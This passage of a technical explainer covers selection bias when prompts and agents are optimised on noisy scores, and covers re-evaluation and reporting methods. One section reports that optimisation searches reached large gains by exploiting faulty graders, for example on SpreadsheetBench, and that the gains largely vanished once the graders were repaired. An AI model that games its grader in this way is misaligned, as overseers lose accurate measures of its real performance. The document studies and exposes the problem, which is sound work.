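A loop that starts from a good instruction can therefore appear to make steady progress without improving held-out accuracy. Hu and Tang started a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, from an instruction it had produced in an earlier run. With 16 selection items, the average gain on those items was 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, while held-out accuracy changed by −1.5 and +0.2. With 256 items, the gains were 6.0 and 3.6 points on the selection items and 4.6 and 2.0 in held-out accuracy. Hu and Tang added half of these runs after seeing the results of the others,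 so this evidence is weaker than the preregistered results.

### Two widely used prompt optimisers

The validation scores of GEPA and MIPROv2 also overstated the gains. GEPA examines a prompt's failures on a few training items, then rewrites the prompt. If the rewrite does better on those items, GEPA scores it once on a validation set. At the end, it returns the prompt with the highest validation score. The table shows the results after 1,000 evaluations, each of which tries one prompt on one item. Each cell gives the apparent gain on the validation set, then the real gain on the 600 held-out items.

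| Task | 16 validation items | 64 items | 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 38.8, real 19.2 | 24.4, real 19.3 | 15.9, real 18.9 |
| Banking77 | 18.8, real 1.2 | 7.5, real 2.4 | 2.9, real 1.2 |
| GSM8K | 6.2, real −0.9 | 3.4, real −0.8 | 1.0, real −0.4 |

On TREC, validating on 16 items made the gain look twice as large as it was, but GEPA returned as good a prompt as it did with 256 items. At a fixed budget, a smaller validation set leaves more evaluations for trying new prompts. GEPA examined failures and rewrote the prompt about 40 times per run with 16 items, compared with three to five times with 256. When Hu and Tang extended the runs to 2,250 evaluations, larger validation sets still didn't produce larger real gains. So a small set may be good enough for GEPA's search even though its scores can't be used to measure progress. GEPA's published results come from separate test sets,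 so this bias doesn't affect them.

MIPROv2 gave a different result because it tries a fixed number of candidates. It chose among 16 proposed instructions in 24 trials regardless of the validation set's size, so a small set saved evaluations but didn't let it try more candidates. On TREC, the real gain was 5.8 points with 16 items and 11.4 with 256, and the larger set did better in all five paired runs. On Banking77 with 16 items, the validation scores showed a gain of 5.0 points for prompts that were really 1.6 points worse than the starting one. Small sets also produce many ties. In three of the ten runs with 16 items, six to nine candidates shared the top score, and MIPROv2 kept the first of them, which was the starting prompt.

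### Does the incumbent's luck block improvements?

A rewrite that doesn't share the incumbent's luck has to be enough better to offset that luck before it can win. Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism lock-in. It resembles the inflated stored scores described earlier, but rescoring the incumbent on the same items doesn't remove it.

Lock-in would block some real improvements, but it would also block harmful rewrites, which are much more common in these loops.

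With 16 items, changes that the loops accepted against an already selected incumbent were overstated by 5.2 points, whereas a model with fresh items predicts 9.7. This would happen if the incumbent's luck counted against each new candidate.

The loops also nearly stopped accepting changes. In runs with 256 items, the share of rewrites that scored above the incumbent fell from 61% in the first round to 1.7% in the last ten rounds, while the share with a positive held-out effect fell only from 50% to 16%. Most of that 16% had effects of less than 1.8 points, within one standard error of zero, so they may be small improvements that the loop missed or rewrites that made no difference.

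In an exploratory comparison on TREC, Hu and Tang gave one loop 64 new items in every round and let another reuse its items. Over three runs, the loop with new items accepted 33 changes, compared with 16 for the other. With new items, 39% of the accepted changes were harmful, compared with 25% with reused items, and the final real gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. The loop apparently accepted changes too easily once the incumbent no longer benefited from an earlier lucky score.

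None of this isolates lock-in as the cause. Later rewrites may share some of the incumbent's luck, and the data don't show how much. The loops with new items also had fewer valid rewrites to choose from, and the difference in harmful changes could be due to chance. A clean test would have to remove the incumbent's luck and change nothing else.

### Stricter rules for accepting a change

The simplest rule, greedy acceptance, adopts the best rewrite whenever it scores above the incumbent. Hu and Tang compared it with three stricter rules in the preregistered study:

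- A McNemar test looks only at items where the two prompts get different results. It accepts the rewrite if equally good prompts would produce so many wins at most 5% of the time. Even with no losses, this takes five wins.
- Select-then-confirm picks the best rewrite on half of the items and accepts it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half.
- A Bayes gate combines the measured gain with knowledge of how good rewrites usually are, taken from a pilot run, and accepts the rewrite if its expected true gain is positive.

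The gate's logic is easiest to see when errors are independent. If true effects average μ with standard deviation s, and a measured gain has a standard error of e, the gate requires a measured gain above

−μ × e²/s².

In the pilot for the small model on TREC, later rewrites changed the score by an average of −9.4 points, with a standard deviation of 7.1. With 16 test items, a realistic standard error is 8 points, and a rewrite has to score about 12 points above the incumbent before we should expect it to be better. With 256 items, the standard error would be 2 points and the required gain about 0.7. Greedy acceptance requires only a gain above zero at either test size, which would be the best threshold only if rewrites made no difference on average.

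Despite this logic, none of the stricter rules beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. The table gives the final real gain with 16 selection items.

| Rule | TREC, 1.5B | TREC, 7B | Banking77 | GSM8K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 13.7 | 14.0 | −0.6 | 1.5 | 7.2 |
| Select-then-confirm | 15.8 | 7.6 | −2.3 | 1.1 | 5.6 |
| Bayes gate | 12.4 | 11.5 | 0.5 | −4.3 | 5.0 |
| McNemar test | 6.3 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |

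The gate ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance on average, with a 95% interval of −4.3 to 0.1, so it is unlikely to offer a worthwhile benefit in these settings. Select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points below, with a standard error of 1.2. The McNemar test was too strict for 16 items. It accepted three changes in 16 TREC runs and missed most of the available improvement. With 64 items the differences were smaller, but greedy acceptance still had the highest average.

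The rules did work in isolation. When Hu and Tang drew 16 fresh items for every decision, a greedy decision lowered real accuracy by 0.47 points on average, while the gate raised it by 0.28. The gate did better mainly because it accepted a change in 8% of decisions, compared with 44% for greedy decisions. More than half of the changes it accepted were still harmful.

This advantage may disappear over a whole run, because luck has already inflated the incumbent's score and made greedy acceptance stricter than it looks. Strict rules can also reject or delay the large early improvements that make up much of the gain on TREC. Another weakness of the gate is that it depends on a pilot. On GSM8K, where the gate did significantly worse than greedy acceptance, the pilot was a single run.

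### When the same agent gets different results

The models in these loops gave nearly the same answers each time, so the errors came mostly from which items the set contained. Agents on long tasks add another source of error, because the same agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) studied this in 1,030 runs of seven methods that repeatedly rewrite an agent's prompts, memory, code or "skills" (written guidance on how to approach tasks).

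Zeng and colleagues retested every version that two of the methods, GEPA and SkillOpt-Lite, had produced in 32 runs on Terminal-Bench. During the runs, each version had made one attempt at each of 18 validation tasks, and scores had risen by 6.9 to 9.0 points, depending on the method and model. When the versions made eight new attempts at the same tasks, the change from the starting version was between +0.4 and −3.2 points. The gains were not real even on the tasks used for selection, and a lucky choice of tasks can't explain the difference because the tasks were the same.

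In a separate test of single choices, Zeng and colleagues made many attempts at 11 tasks with each of 100 skills. They showed selectors only the first attempt or two and used the rest to measure quality. Choosing by the result of one attempt picked the better of two skills 49.7% of the time, no better than chance. Language-model judges that read the whole attempt picked the better skill 45.4% to 49.0% of the time.

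This is a hard test. If one skill solves a task 60% of the time and another 50%, a selector that sees one attempt with each will pick the better skill only 55% of the time, if it breaks ties at random. The result shows that single attempts carry almost no information about differences of this size, but scores averaged over many tasks may be more informative.

Another pool of 100 skills did contain some that were better than typical. A typical skill succeeded on 49.2% of attempts at ten new tasks, and choosing the best skill for each task gave an estimated 61.8%. If all the skills had been equally good, luck alone would have raised that estimate to about 58.4%, so real differences added about 3.4 points. The paper also cites one skill that beat the pool's average by 8.3 points over 160 attempts. This is weaker evidence, because the standard error over 160 attempts can be up to 4 points, in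 which case the best of 100 equally good skills could lead by about 10 points by chance.

In 16 runs of SkillOpt-Lite, averaging 16 attempts per validation task instead of using one raised the mean final test score from 61.4% to 64.4%. The best version's score rose from 64.8% to 72.7%, but the best of several runs is itself a selected result. The mean is the fairer comparison, though Zeng and colleagues give no margin of error for it. With single attempts, an ordinary version sometimes scored as high as 80% by luck, and the search then stalled within four rounds because no new version could beat that score. This is the same kind of barrier as lock-in, but here repeated attempts can remove it, using 16 times as much compute for validation.

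Luck of this size also affects comparisons between search methods. In 171 results from nine papers, the proposed method led its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points, and none of the results included an uncertainty estimate. On Terminal-Bench, detecting a difference that small with 80% probability would take about 23 runs of each method. Comparing four methods with one run each identified the best one only 33% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

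### Why one study finds real gains and the other finds few

The two studies had very different starting points. On TREC, Hu and Tang's loops began with a one-sentence instruction that left a lot of room for improvement. For Qwen3.5-4B, the first round delivered 90% to 112% of the final gain, and an improvement that large is visible even on 16 items. Zeng and colleagues mostly started from agents that already worked, on tasks where a typical change makes a small difference and the result of a single attempt is very noisy. When Hu and Tang started from a good instruction, their real gains were also small, between −1.5 and 4.6 points.

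Zeng and colleagues also read the evolved prompts from searches that had produced large gains, picked out the one rule in each that seemed most responsible, and added it to the original agent. Across 27 combinations of model and benchmark, this recovered a median of 90% of the gain. The rule often worked by satisfying a faulty grader. On SpreadsheetBench, for example, the grader treated every formula as an empty cell, so telling the agent to write plain values raised scores by 26 to 40 points. When Zeng and colleagues repaired such graders and scored the same prompts again, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

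Some large gains were real. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, two methods that rewrite an agent's code gained 16 to 32 points with two of the models. The original agent remembered only its last two steps, and changing that setting gained 29 points in a single run. On HotpotQA, which tests question answering over several articles, GEPA kept a gain of 5 to 8 points after the repair because it had improved the agent's searches.

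Searches with noisy scores therefore find changes that raise scores on many items at once, whether by real improvement or by exploiting the scorer. Testing on held-out items reveals lucky gains but not exploits, because the same faulty grader scores those items too. In the TREC results, the small Qwen model started at 10.5% accuracy, and a handwritten instruction defining all 50 question types raised that only to 11.3%. The best instructions from the loops helped far more, but they also gave worked examples and constrained the answer format, so part of the gain may have come from writing labels in the form the grader expected.

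These findings suggest using a small set while improvements are large, then moving to a larger set, or more attempts per task, once apparent gains shrink to the size of the noise. Neither study tested such a schedule. MIPROv2's results and the loops on TREC suggest that the larger set would improve the choice of candidate, but GEPA's results suggest that it could use up evaluations that would be more useful for testing new candidates.

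### What the formal methods guarantee

Two methods that predate language models rewriting their own prompts limit how much information a search gets about the test items, and therefore how closely it can fit them. In 2015, Dwork and colleagues proposed the reusable holdout, which lets an analyst check many ideas against the same held-out data but releases only limited, slightly noisy information about it. That year, Blum and Hardt also proposed the Ladder for machine-learning competitions. It updates a competitor's public score only when a new entry beats the previous best by a clear margin. A greedy loop has no such limit, because a lead of one item is enough to change the incumbent. Hu and Tang didn't test either method.

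More recent work concentrates on two narrower aims: controlling the risk of each acceptance, and reporting performance honestly after a search has finished.

ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, addresses the first. The method compares a candidate with the incumbent on the same items, one item at a time, and ignores items where both succeed or both fail. It keeps a running total:

1. Start at 1.
2. Multiply by 1.5 whenever only the candidate is right, and by 0.5 whenever only the incumbent is right.
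3. Accept the candidate if the total reaches 20. Reject it if the items run out first.

Eight wins in a row are enough to bring the total to 20, since 1.5⁸ is about 25.6, but one loss raises the number of wins needed to ten. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the total is at most 1 on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The search can therefore check the total after every item and stop early without raising that 5% limit. An ordinary significance test loses its guarantee if someone checks it repeatedly and stops at the first good result.

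The 5% applies to each candidate, so a search that tests 100 useless candidates could still accept five of them on average. The guarantee also requires that the items haven't already influenced the candidate. Hu and Tang note that it no longer holds if the candidate was chosen as the best of several on those items, or if earlier rounds used the same items. ZayxShawn accepts that the theory doesn't cover a search that reuses its items, and relies on experiments for that case.

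In those experiments, small Qwen models rewrote their prompts using 40 reused items. When no large improvement was available and answers were partly random, greedy acceptance adopted 13 to 21 changes per run on mathematics problems, and 72% to 100% of them did not improve results on 120 separate items. PACE adopted fewer than one change per run. The smallest model lost 4.9 points under greedy acceptance, but the largest lost nothing, even though none of its changes helped. Hu and Tang's preregistered runs didn't reproduce a clear loss either.

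ZayxShawn also planted a harmful instruction that the search could remove for a large gain. PACE and a McNemar-style test on a fixed number of items each made only that change. When the available gain was smaller, about 18 points, PACE gained 14 points and greedy acceptance gained 18.

PACE is best suited to cases where accepting a bad change is much worse than missing an improvement. It can't detect small gains with few items, because it needs at least eight more wins than losses. In Hu and Tang's tests of single decisions with 16 fresh items, PACE accepted so rarely that it had almost no effect, while greedy acceptance caused a small average loss. With 128 items, PACE gained 0.43 points per decision and greedy acceptance gained 0.50.

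*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* proposes SIREN, a method for reporting scores that leaves the search unchanged. After the search ends, the developer freezes a shortlist of candidates and takes a pool of items that the search never used. SIREN randomly splits this pool in half ten times. Each time, it uses one half to weight the candidates, giving higher scorers more weight, and the other half to measure them. The estimate is the weighted average score over all ten splits. Resampling then gives a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the weights and the measurements.

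With enough test items, the intervals have the stated coverage for the performance of this shortlist under this weighting rule, provided the weights change smoothly with the scores. In a simulation with nearly tied candidates, 95% intervals contained the true value 89.8% of the time when the rule always took the top scorer, and 93.7% to 96.0% of the time with smooth weights. The intervals don't account for the possibility that running the search again would produce a different shortlist.

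With smooth weights, SIREN estimates a weighted average of the candidates' accuracies. In the main experiments, each candidate's weight is proportional to e^score, with accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1. Two candidates with accuracies of 70% and 60% then get weights of 52.5% and 47.5%, so SIREN estimates about 65%. That is the expected accuracy of a system that picks between the two at random with those probabilities, but a developer who deploys the better candidate will get 70%.

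In the paper's headline comparison, across two MMLU-Pro subjects and two search methods, the best score on the evaluation items was 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value on average, while SIREN's estimates were within 0.2 points of it. Because the reference is the performance of the smoothly weighted rule, some of that difference comes from deploying a different mixture of candidates rather than from inflation, as the paper acknowledges. SIREN is useful for comparing search procedures under a rule fixed in advance, but a developer deploying a particular prompt still has to measure that prompt on new items.

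## Spending a re-evaluation budget and reporting the winner

A developer with measurements to spare should use most of them to re-score a shortlist of the leading candidates, and the rest to measure the final winner on items not used to choose it. Developers usually do this at the end of a search, before anyone relies on the result. The shortlist also needs new scores whenever the scorer changes. A developer can detect many such changes by regularly re-scoring the same saved outputs and comparing the new scores with the old ones.

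### The winner alone or a shortlist

Re-scoring only the winner corrects the reported score but can't improve the choice. In the earlier example with 16 candidates, where quality and scoring error both have a standard deviation of 1, the winner's score averages 2.50 and its quality 1.25. A new score for the winner would average 1.25, matching its average quality, but any better candidate ranked below it would still not be selected.

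Comparing the winner with the runner-up is fair only if both get new scores. The runner-up's old score is inflated too, averaging 1.82 when its expected quality is only 0.91. Switching whenever that old score is higher than the winner's new one would therefore mean switching more often than not.

Re-scoring a shortlist can improve both the choice and the number:

1. Take the leading candidates by stored score.
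2. Score all of them with the current scorer on the same new items, and choose one.
3. Score the chosen candidate and the starting point on further items that neither the search nor the shortlist used, and report that result.

Without step 3, some of the winner's curse would remain in the reported number.

The new items also have to differ in content from those available to the search. After their study of prompt-rewriting loops, Hu and Tang found 12 questions that appeared word for word in both one task's held-out set and the items available to the search. Removing them didn't change the main results, but the overlap shows that separate item numbers don't rule out duplicate questions.

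### More candidates or more measurements

Suppose the 16 candidates each have one score and the developer can take 16 more measurements. The developer could score every candidate again, or draw 16 new candidates and score each once. The table also shows a third plan, which scores the top four candidates three more times each, chooses the one with the highest average, and uses four new measurements of the winner for the report. Each plan uses 32 measurements, including the original 16. Quality has a standard deviation of 1, and the third plan's quality figures are approximate.

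| Plan | Quality, error spread 1 | Inflation | Quality, error spread 2 | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 candidates, two scores each | 1.44 | 0.72 | 1.02 | 2.04 |
| 32 candidates, one score each | 1.46 | 1.46 | 0.93 | 3.70 |
| 16 candidates, then a shortlist of four | 1.53 | 0 | 1.15 | 0 |

With an error spread of 1, measuring 32 candidates once and measuring 16 candidates twice lead to almost equally good choices, but the winner's score is twice as inflated with 32 candidates. With a spread of 2, measuring 16 candidates twice gives both a better choice and a less inflated score. The two plans lead to equally good choices at a spread of about 1.09, where real differences account for slightly less than half the variance in single scores.

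The shortlist does better than either because it uses no more measurements on candidates that are unlikely to win. Its reported score is right on average, but it comes from only four measurements, so its standard error is 0.5 with the smaller error spread and 1.0 with the larger. If the developer instead reported the average score used to pick the winner, that score would be too high by about 0.38 with the smaller spread and 1.15 with the larger.

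Generating new candidates also takes compute. Using 32 candidates instead of 16 doubles the number to generate, though the number of measurements is the same. This matters a lot when a language model writes long answers and a small reward model scores them, but much less when the candidates are prompts, because a prompt takes one model call to write and perhaps hundreds to test.

These figures apply only if each new measurement has an independent error. If half of the error variance at a spread of 1 comes from errors the judge repeats when it rescores the same output, a second score from that judge removes only a quarter of the error variance, and the winner's quality is 1.34 instead of 1.44. Drawing more candidates would then look better, at 1.46, though a larger pool is also more likely to contain an output that exploits the scorer. Spending the money on a different scorer may be better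 than either option.

### Optimal computing budget allocation

A fixed shortlist gives every member the same number of new measurements. Optimal computing budget allocation, a method from the simulation of factories and other systems, adjusts the numbers as results come in. Li and Gao (2022), in *Convergence Rate Analysis for Optimal Computing Budget Allocation Algorithms*, give the rule in this form. Let σ be the standard deviation of a single measurement of a candidate, and let d be the gap between that candidate's average and the leader's. Each candidate other than the leader gets measurements in proportion to

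w = σ² / d²,

and the leader gets measurements in proportion to

σ(leader) × √(sum of w²/σ² over the other candidates).

A candidate half as far behind the leader therefore gets four times as many measurements, and so does one whose measurements have twice the standard deviation. The leader gets a large share because every comparison involves it.

Suppose four prompts average 80, 78, 76 and 70, with equally noisy measurements. The gaps are 2, 4 and 10, so out of 200 measurements the prompts should get about 89, 86, 22 and 3. The developer doesn't know the true gaps and has to estimate them along the way:

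1. Measure every candidate a few times.
2. Calculate the averages, find the leader, and work out what share of the measurements each candidate should have.
3. Measure the candidate that is furthest below its share.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the budget runs out, then choose the highest average.

The developer can add several measurements at a time to recalculate less often, but Li and Gao relay advice to keep the batches small, since large ones can lead to a poor allocation. Adding one at a time is sensible when measurements are expensive.

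Li and Gao proved that if noise is normal and its size is known, the chance of a wrong choice eventually falls exponentially with the number of measurements, n, at the best possible rate. The error in an estimated average shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. Finding the best candidate can therefore take far fewer measurements than measuring its quality precisely, which is another reason to budget for the final measurement separately.

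The guarantee applies to very large budgets, and the method can go wrong with small ones. If two candidates tie by luck, d is close to zero and the formula gives them nearly all the measurements. A good candidate whose first scores were unluckily low may get hardly any. *A Budget-Adaptive Allocation Rule for Optimal Computing Budget Allocation* (2023) derives a rule that takes the size of the budget into account. The basic formula also assumes that candidates' errors are independent. If the candidates all answer the same test items, it is simpler to give the leader and its close rivals the same extra items than to give each a different number of items.

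### Sequential halving

Sequential halving needs no estimate of the gaps and runs in a few large batches, which suits evaluations that can run in parallel. Karnin and colleagues proposed it in 2013. As *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2015) describes it, the method measures all the candidates equally, drops the worse half, and repeats until one remains. *A Batch Sequential Halving Algorithm without Performance Degradation* (2024) gives the number of new measurements per candidate in each round as

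total budget / (candidates still in × number of rounds),

rounded down. The number of rounds is log₂ of the starting number of candidates, rounded up. With 16 candidates and 256 measurements, there are four rounds of 64.

| Round | Candidates | New measurements each | Total each so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| 3 | 4 | 16 | 28 |
| 4 | 2 | 32 | 60 |

An equal split would give every candidate 16 measurements, whereas here the two finalists get 60 each. The risk is that the first round drops half the candidates after only four measurements each, so a good candidate with unlucky scores can be permanently eliminated.

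*Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification with Heterogeneous Reward Variances* (2023) reports that the method is close to optimal when all candidates are equally noisy, and extends it to unequal noise. Noise can differ a good deal between agents. A single attempt has a variance of 0.25 for an agent that succeeds half the time but about 0.05 for one that succeeds 95% of the time.

A developer who doesn't know the necessary budget can start with a small one and double it until the result is good enough. The 2015 paper shows that this uses at most twice the necessary budget.

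The averages from sequential halving are not safe to report. *On conditional versus marginal bias in multi-armed bandits* (2020) proves that they are too low on average, both overall and for candidates that don't win. A candidate that scores low by chance is eliminated and keeps its low average, while one that scores high by chance gets more measurements that correct its average. The gap between the winner and the eliminated candidates will therefore tend to look larger than it is. The final winner should get a new measurement, as after any other selection.

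### Choosing which old scores to renew

These allocation methods assume that all measurements come from the same scorer. In an archive that mixes old and new scores, a candidate is worth re-scoring if its old score may no longer apply, if it has few measurements, or if its score is so close to the leader's that a new one could change the choice.

In *Behavior-based Neuroevolutionary Training in Reinforcement Learning*, Stork, Tichelmann and colleagues (2021) decide which candidates to re-measure by comparing them with the current champion. Their search evolves small neural networks to control agents and re-scores the champion in every round. A challenger is measured again only if its first score beats the champion's average, and it takes over only if its own average is then higher. This avoids spending measurements on hopeless candidates, but a good challenger with an unlucky first score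 is never measured again.

A standard value-of-information calculation can combine all three considerations. Let m be a candidate's expected quality after shrinkage, v the remaining variance in what its quality might be, and e² the variance of one new measurement. A new score will change the candidate's expected quality by an amount with standard deviation

u = v / √(v + e²).

If the candidate is d behind the leader, the expected improvement in the final choice from measuring it once more is

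u φ(d/u) − d Φ(−d/u),

where φ and Φ are the normal density and cumulative probability, as before. Age enters through v, because random drift makes an old score less reliable. The developer should subtract any known shift in the scorer first.

In this example, the leader has an expected quality of 1.2. As in the earlier example with drift, average quality is 0, and quality, error and drift each have a spread of 1.

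| Candidate's score | Expected quality | Value of one new measurement |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0, one old measurement | 1.0 | 0.121 |
| 2.0, one recent measurement | 1.0 | 0.082 |
| 0.6, one old measurement | 0.2 | 0.005 |
| 1.11, average of nine recent measurements | 1.0 | 0.001 |

The old score near the top is the most valuable to renew, while the equally old score of 0.6 can wait, so age alone is a poor guide to which candidates to re-test. The same calculation applies to the leader, with d as its lead over the next candidate. If some candidates cost more to test than others, the developer should divide the value of each re-test by its cost.

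This calculation accounts for only the next measurement, so it undervalues candidates that would need several new scores to overtake the leader. Its adjustment for the age of scores is only as accurate as the drift estimate, so re-scoring the whole shortlist is safer after a change of scorer.

### How many items the final comparison needs

The most important number in a report is usually the gain over the starting point. If both versions answer the same n items, their results differ on a share q of the items, and their true accuracies differ by Δ, then the per-item difference has variance v = q − Δ². The standard error of the gain is √(v/n).

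Hu and Tang found variances of about 0.03 to 0.2 per item when a rewrite replaced an existing instruction. The table uses 0.1.

| Items | Standard error of the gain |
|---|---|
| 16 | 7.9 points |
| 64 | 4.0 points |
| 256 | 2.0 points |
| 1,000 | 1.0 point |

Detecting a real gain of Δ with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level takes about 7.85v/Δ² items. With v = 0.1, that is about 80 items for a gain of 10 points, 310 for 5 points and nearly 2,000 for 2 points.

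If two versions with accuracies near 70% answered separate sets of items, the variance would be about 0.42 instead of 0.1, and the same precision would take more than four times as many items. The two versions should also run at the same time on the same system. In Hu and Tang's runs, the starting instruction's accuracy on one fixed set of math problems varied from 61.0% to 64.3% because the model's outputs depended slightly on server load.

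Hu and Tang also tested how much a small audit set improves the accuracy of a search's reported gain. After 19 rounds, they scored the starting and current instructions on items that the search had never used. With 64 items, this took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the 1,280 that a search with 16 selection items nominally uses to score candidates. The table shows the root-mean-square error of the reported gain, in points. This measure of typical error gives extra weight to large errors.

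| Source of the reported gain | 16 selection items | 64 items | 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search's own scores | 15.5 | 9.0 | 4.7 |
| Search's own scores, after shrinkage | 10.7 | 7.6 | 5.3 |
| Audit on 16 unused items | 10.7 | 11.9 | 12.3 |
| Audit on 64 unused items | 5.7 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| Audit on 128 unused items | 4.4 | 4.9 | 5.1 |

For searches with 16 selection items, the 64-item audit cut the error from 15.5 points to 5.7 and removed an average overstatement of 10.8 points. A single audit is still imprecise, since its error is almost as large as the average real gain in these runs, 6.2 points. That error implies a variance of about 0.17 per item, near the top of Hu and Tang's range. The variance is probably this high because the start and end of a search differ more than two neighbouring rewrites do.

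With 256 selection items, even the 128-item audit had a slightly larger error than the search's own scores, which were too high by only 1.8 points on average. An audit much smaller than the selection set can replace a small bias with a larger random error. A developer who already has a large selection set should plan an audit set of at least a similar size.

A developer who searches further after a disappointing audit needs new items for the next one.

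### Correcting the number without new data

When no unused items are available, the developer can only correct the existing scores. Shrinkage is the easiest correction, and it removed almost all of the average overstatement in Hu and Tang's searches with 16 selection items. But the average error in individual settings still ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points. Shrinkage corrected too much where the early gains were large and real, and too little where the incumbent had accumulated lucky scores on the reused items.

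*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019) corrects the winner's score without assuming anything about how quality varies between candidates. Suppose two prompts score 80 and 79, each with an independent standard error of 3. To win, the first prompt had to score above the runner-up's 79, so the method treats its score as a draw from a normal distribution with everything below 79 cut off. It then estimates the winner's true quality as the value that would make such a draw equally likely to fall above or below 80. This estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low.

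| Runner-up's score | Corrected estimate for a winner with 80 |
|---|---|
| 70 | 80.0 |
| 77 | 79.1 |
| 79 | 74.5 |
| 79.5 | 68.0 |

A clear win needs no correction, and the method makes almost none. After a very close win, the method can lower the estimate so far that it is hard to believe, and the confidence interval becomes very wide. With the runner-up at 79, the 95% interval runs from about 47 to 85, compared with 74 to 86 if the developer ignores selection.

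An alternative called projection widens the interval enough to cover the true values of all the candidates at once. For 16 candidates with independent errors, this means 2.95 standard errors on each side instead of 1.96, so the interval is about 71 to 89. It stays that wide even when one candidate is far ahead. Andrews and colleagues therefore propose a hybrid that uses the first method but limits the interval's width. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2024), the journal version, applies these corrections to the choice of job-training programmes.

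The hybrid also has a drawback. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) points out that the hybrid's intervals never quite shrink to ordinary ones when the winner is obvious, because the method reserves part of its permitted error for the projection step. In *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) add some randomness to the selection, which gives shorter intervals than existing methods with little loss in the quality of the choice. They suggest leaderboards as one use. A developer would have to plan this before choosing, since it changes how the winner is picked.

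In *Valuing Winners*, Berman and colleagues compared nine kinds of correction in simulated experiments, most of them with two options and up to 100 people. No method was best for every purpose:

- For choosing an option, nothing beat taking the highest average on all the data.
- For an unbiased estimate when the options were similar, cross-fitting worked best. It picks a winner on each half of the data, measures it on the other half and averages the two results.
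- When one option was far ahead, the uncorrected average was best for every purpose.
- For confidence intervals with moderate differences, the hybrid and a new method based on empirical likelihood worked best.

Cross-fitting can select a different winner on each half of the data, so its estimate may average the scores of two candidates when the developer will deploy only one. Choosing on half the data also causes more errors. If two candidates differ by one standard error of the difference, a choice based on all the data is wrong 16% of the time, and one based on half is wrong 24% of the time. A developer can avoid the extra errors by choosing on all the data and using cross-fitting only for the estimate, but the estimate may then describe a different candidate.

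Berman and colleagues sort their advice by effect size relative to the variation between individuals, which doesn't transfer well to AI evaluations with thousands of items. Measuring the gap in standard errors is more useful. With 50 people per option, their "large" effect puts the options four standard errors apart, and their "small" effect puts them one apart. The difference between two prompts with accuracies of 70% and 75% is a very small effect on their scale, but with 2,500 separate items each, the prompts are about four standard errors apart, so the uncorrected average should be fine.

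All of these corrections assume that scores were right on average before selection. They can't remove an error that the scorer makes every time, a shift in an old score, or the luck that a search has accumulated over many rounds.

### When separate data don't help

Splitting the data works when each half contains real measurements of the candidates, but it can fail completely if a fitted model supplies the scores. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows this failure with a simple construction.

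Suppose an outcome depends on a setting t between 0 and 1. It rises in a straight line from 0 to 100 as t goes from 0 to 0.99, then drops back to 0 at t = 1. A developer collects unlimited data at random values of t and fits a straight line through the origin. The line has a slope of 99.5 and fits well, with a typical error of 5.8 on a 100-point scale. Because the line always rises, the developer picks t = 1 and expects an outcome of 99.5, but the real outcome is 0.

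Now suppose the developer chooses the setting with a line fitted to half of the data and checks it with a line fitted to the other half. Both lines are the same, so the check also gives 99.5. This estimate is wrong because a straight line has the wrong shape for this outcome (statisticians call such a model misspecified), and the developer has chosen a setting where the line fits badly. Splitting the data would remove an error caused by noise, but not this one.

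The sudden drop is artificial, but Bastani and colleagues argue that in settings with many variables, such errors can go unnoticed in many more places. They also simulated assigning refugees to cities, using data in which no assignment could do better than chance. The standard method, which evaluates its choices with a fitted model, still reported employment gains of around 60%.

Reward models are fitted to data, so a second reward model trained on similar preferences can make the same mistakes as the one that picked the winner. Test results and human ratings of the chosen answers avoid this problem, provided the tests and ratings are sound.

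Model scores can still make estimates from a small number of real measurements more precise. Bastani and colleagues recommend a known method that starts from a model's predictions and corrects them with measured outcomes, which gives an unbiased result however poor the model is. A simple version works for a single winner. Suppose a judge passes 82% of 2,000 new outputs, and people check a random 200 of them. If people fail 16 of the 200 (8%) that the judge passed and pass 4 (2%) that the judge failed, the judge's pass rate is 6 points too high, and the corrected estimate is 76%. Its standard error is about 2.4 points, compared with 3.0 for the human ratings alone.

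### What to report

Hu and Tang recommend that studies of self-improving systems publish a held-out score and its standard error next to the score used for selection. For example, a developer might report that the winning prompt scored 79% on the 100 items used to choose it and 74% on 400 unused items, with a standard error of 2.2 points. The developer might add that it beat the starting prompt by 4.0 points on those 400 items, with a standard error of 1.6 points. Readers can then see how much selection inflated the score and how certain the gain is.

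A full report should state:

- the winner's score on unused items, with the number of items and the standard error
- the gain over the starting point on the same items, with its own standard error
- the score that won the selection, labelled as such
- how many candidates the developer tried, including those tested privately or discarded, and how many rounds the search ran
- how many items and attempts each selection score used, and whether the search reused the items
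- the selection rule, including how it broke ties and whether there was a shortlist
- the scorer's exact version, prompt and settings, and the dates of the scores
- any change in the scorer or the test during the search, and which candidates the developer re-scored afterwards
- whether the final measurement came from the scorer that guided the search or from an independent one
- any statistical correction, with its assumptions and the uncorrected number
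- how many times the developer ran the whole search, and whether the result is the average run or the best one
- the cost of generating candidates and of scoring them, listed separately
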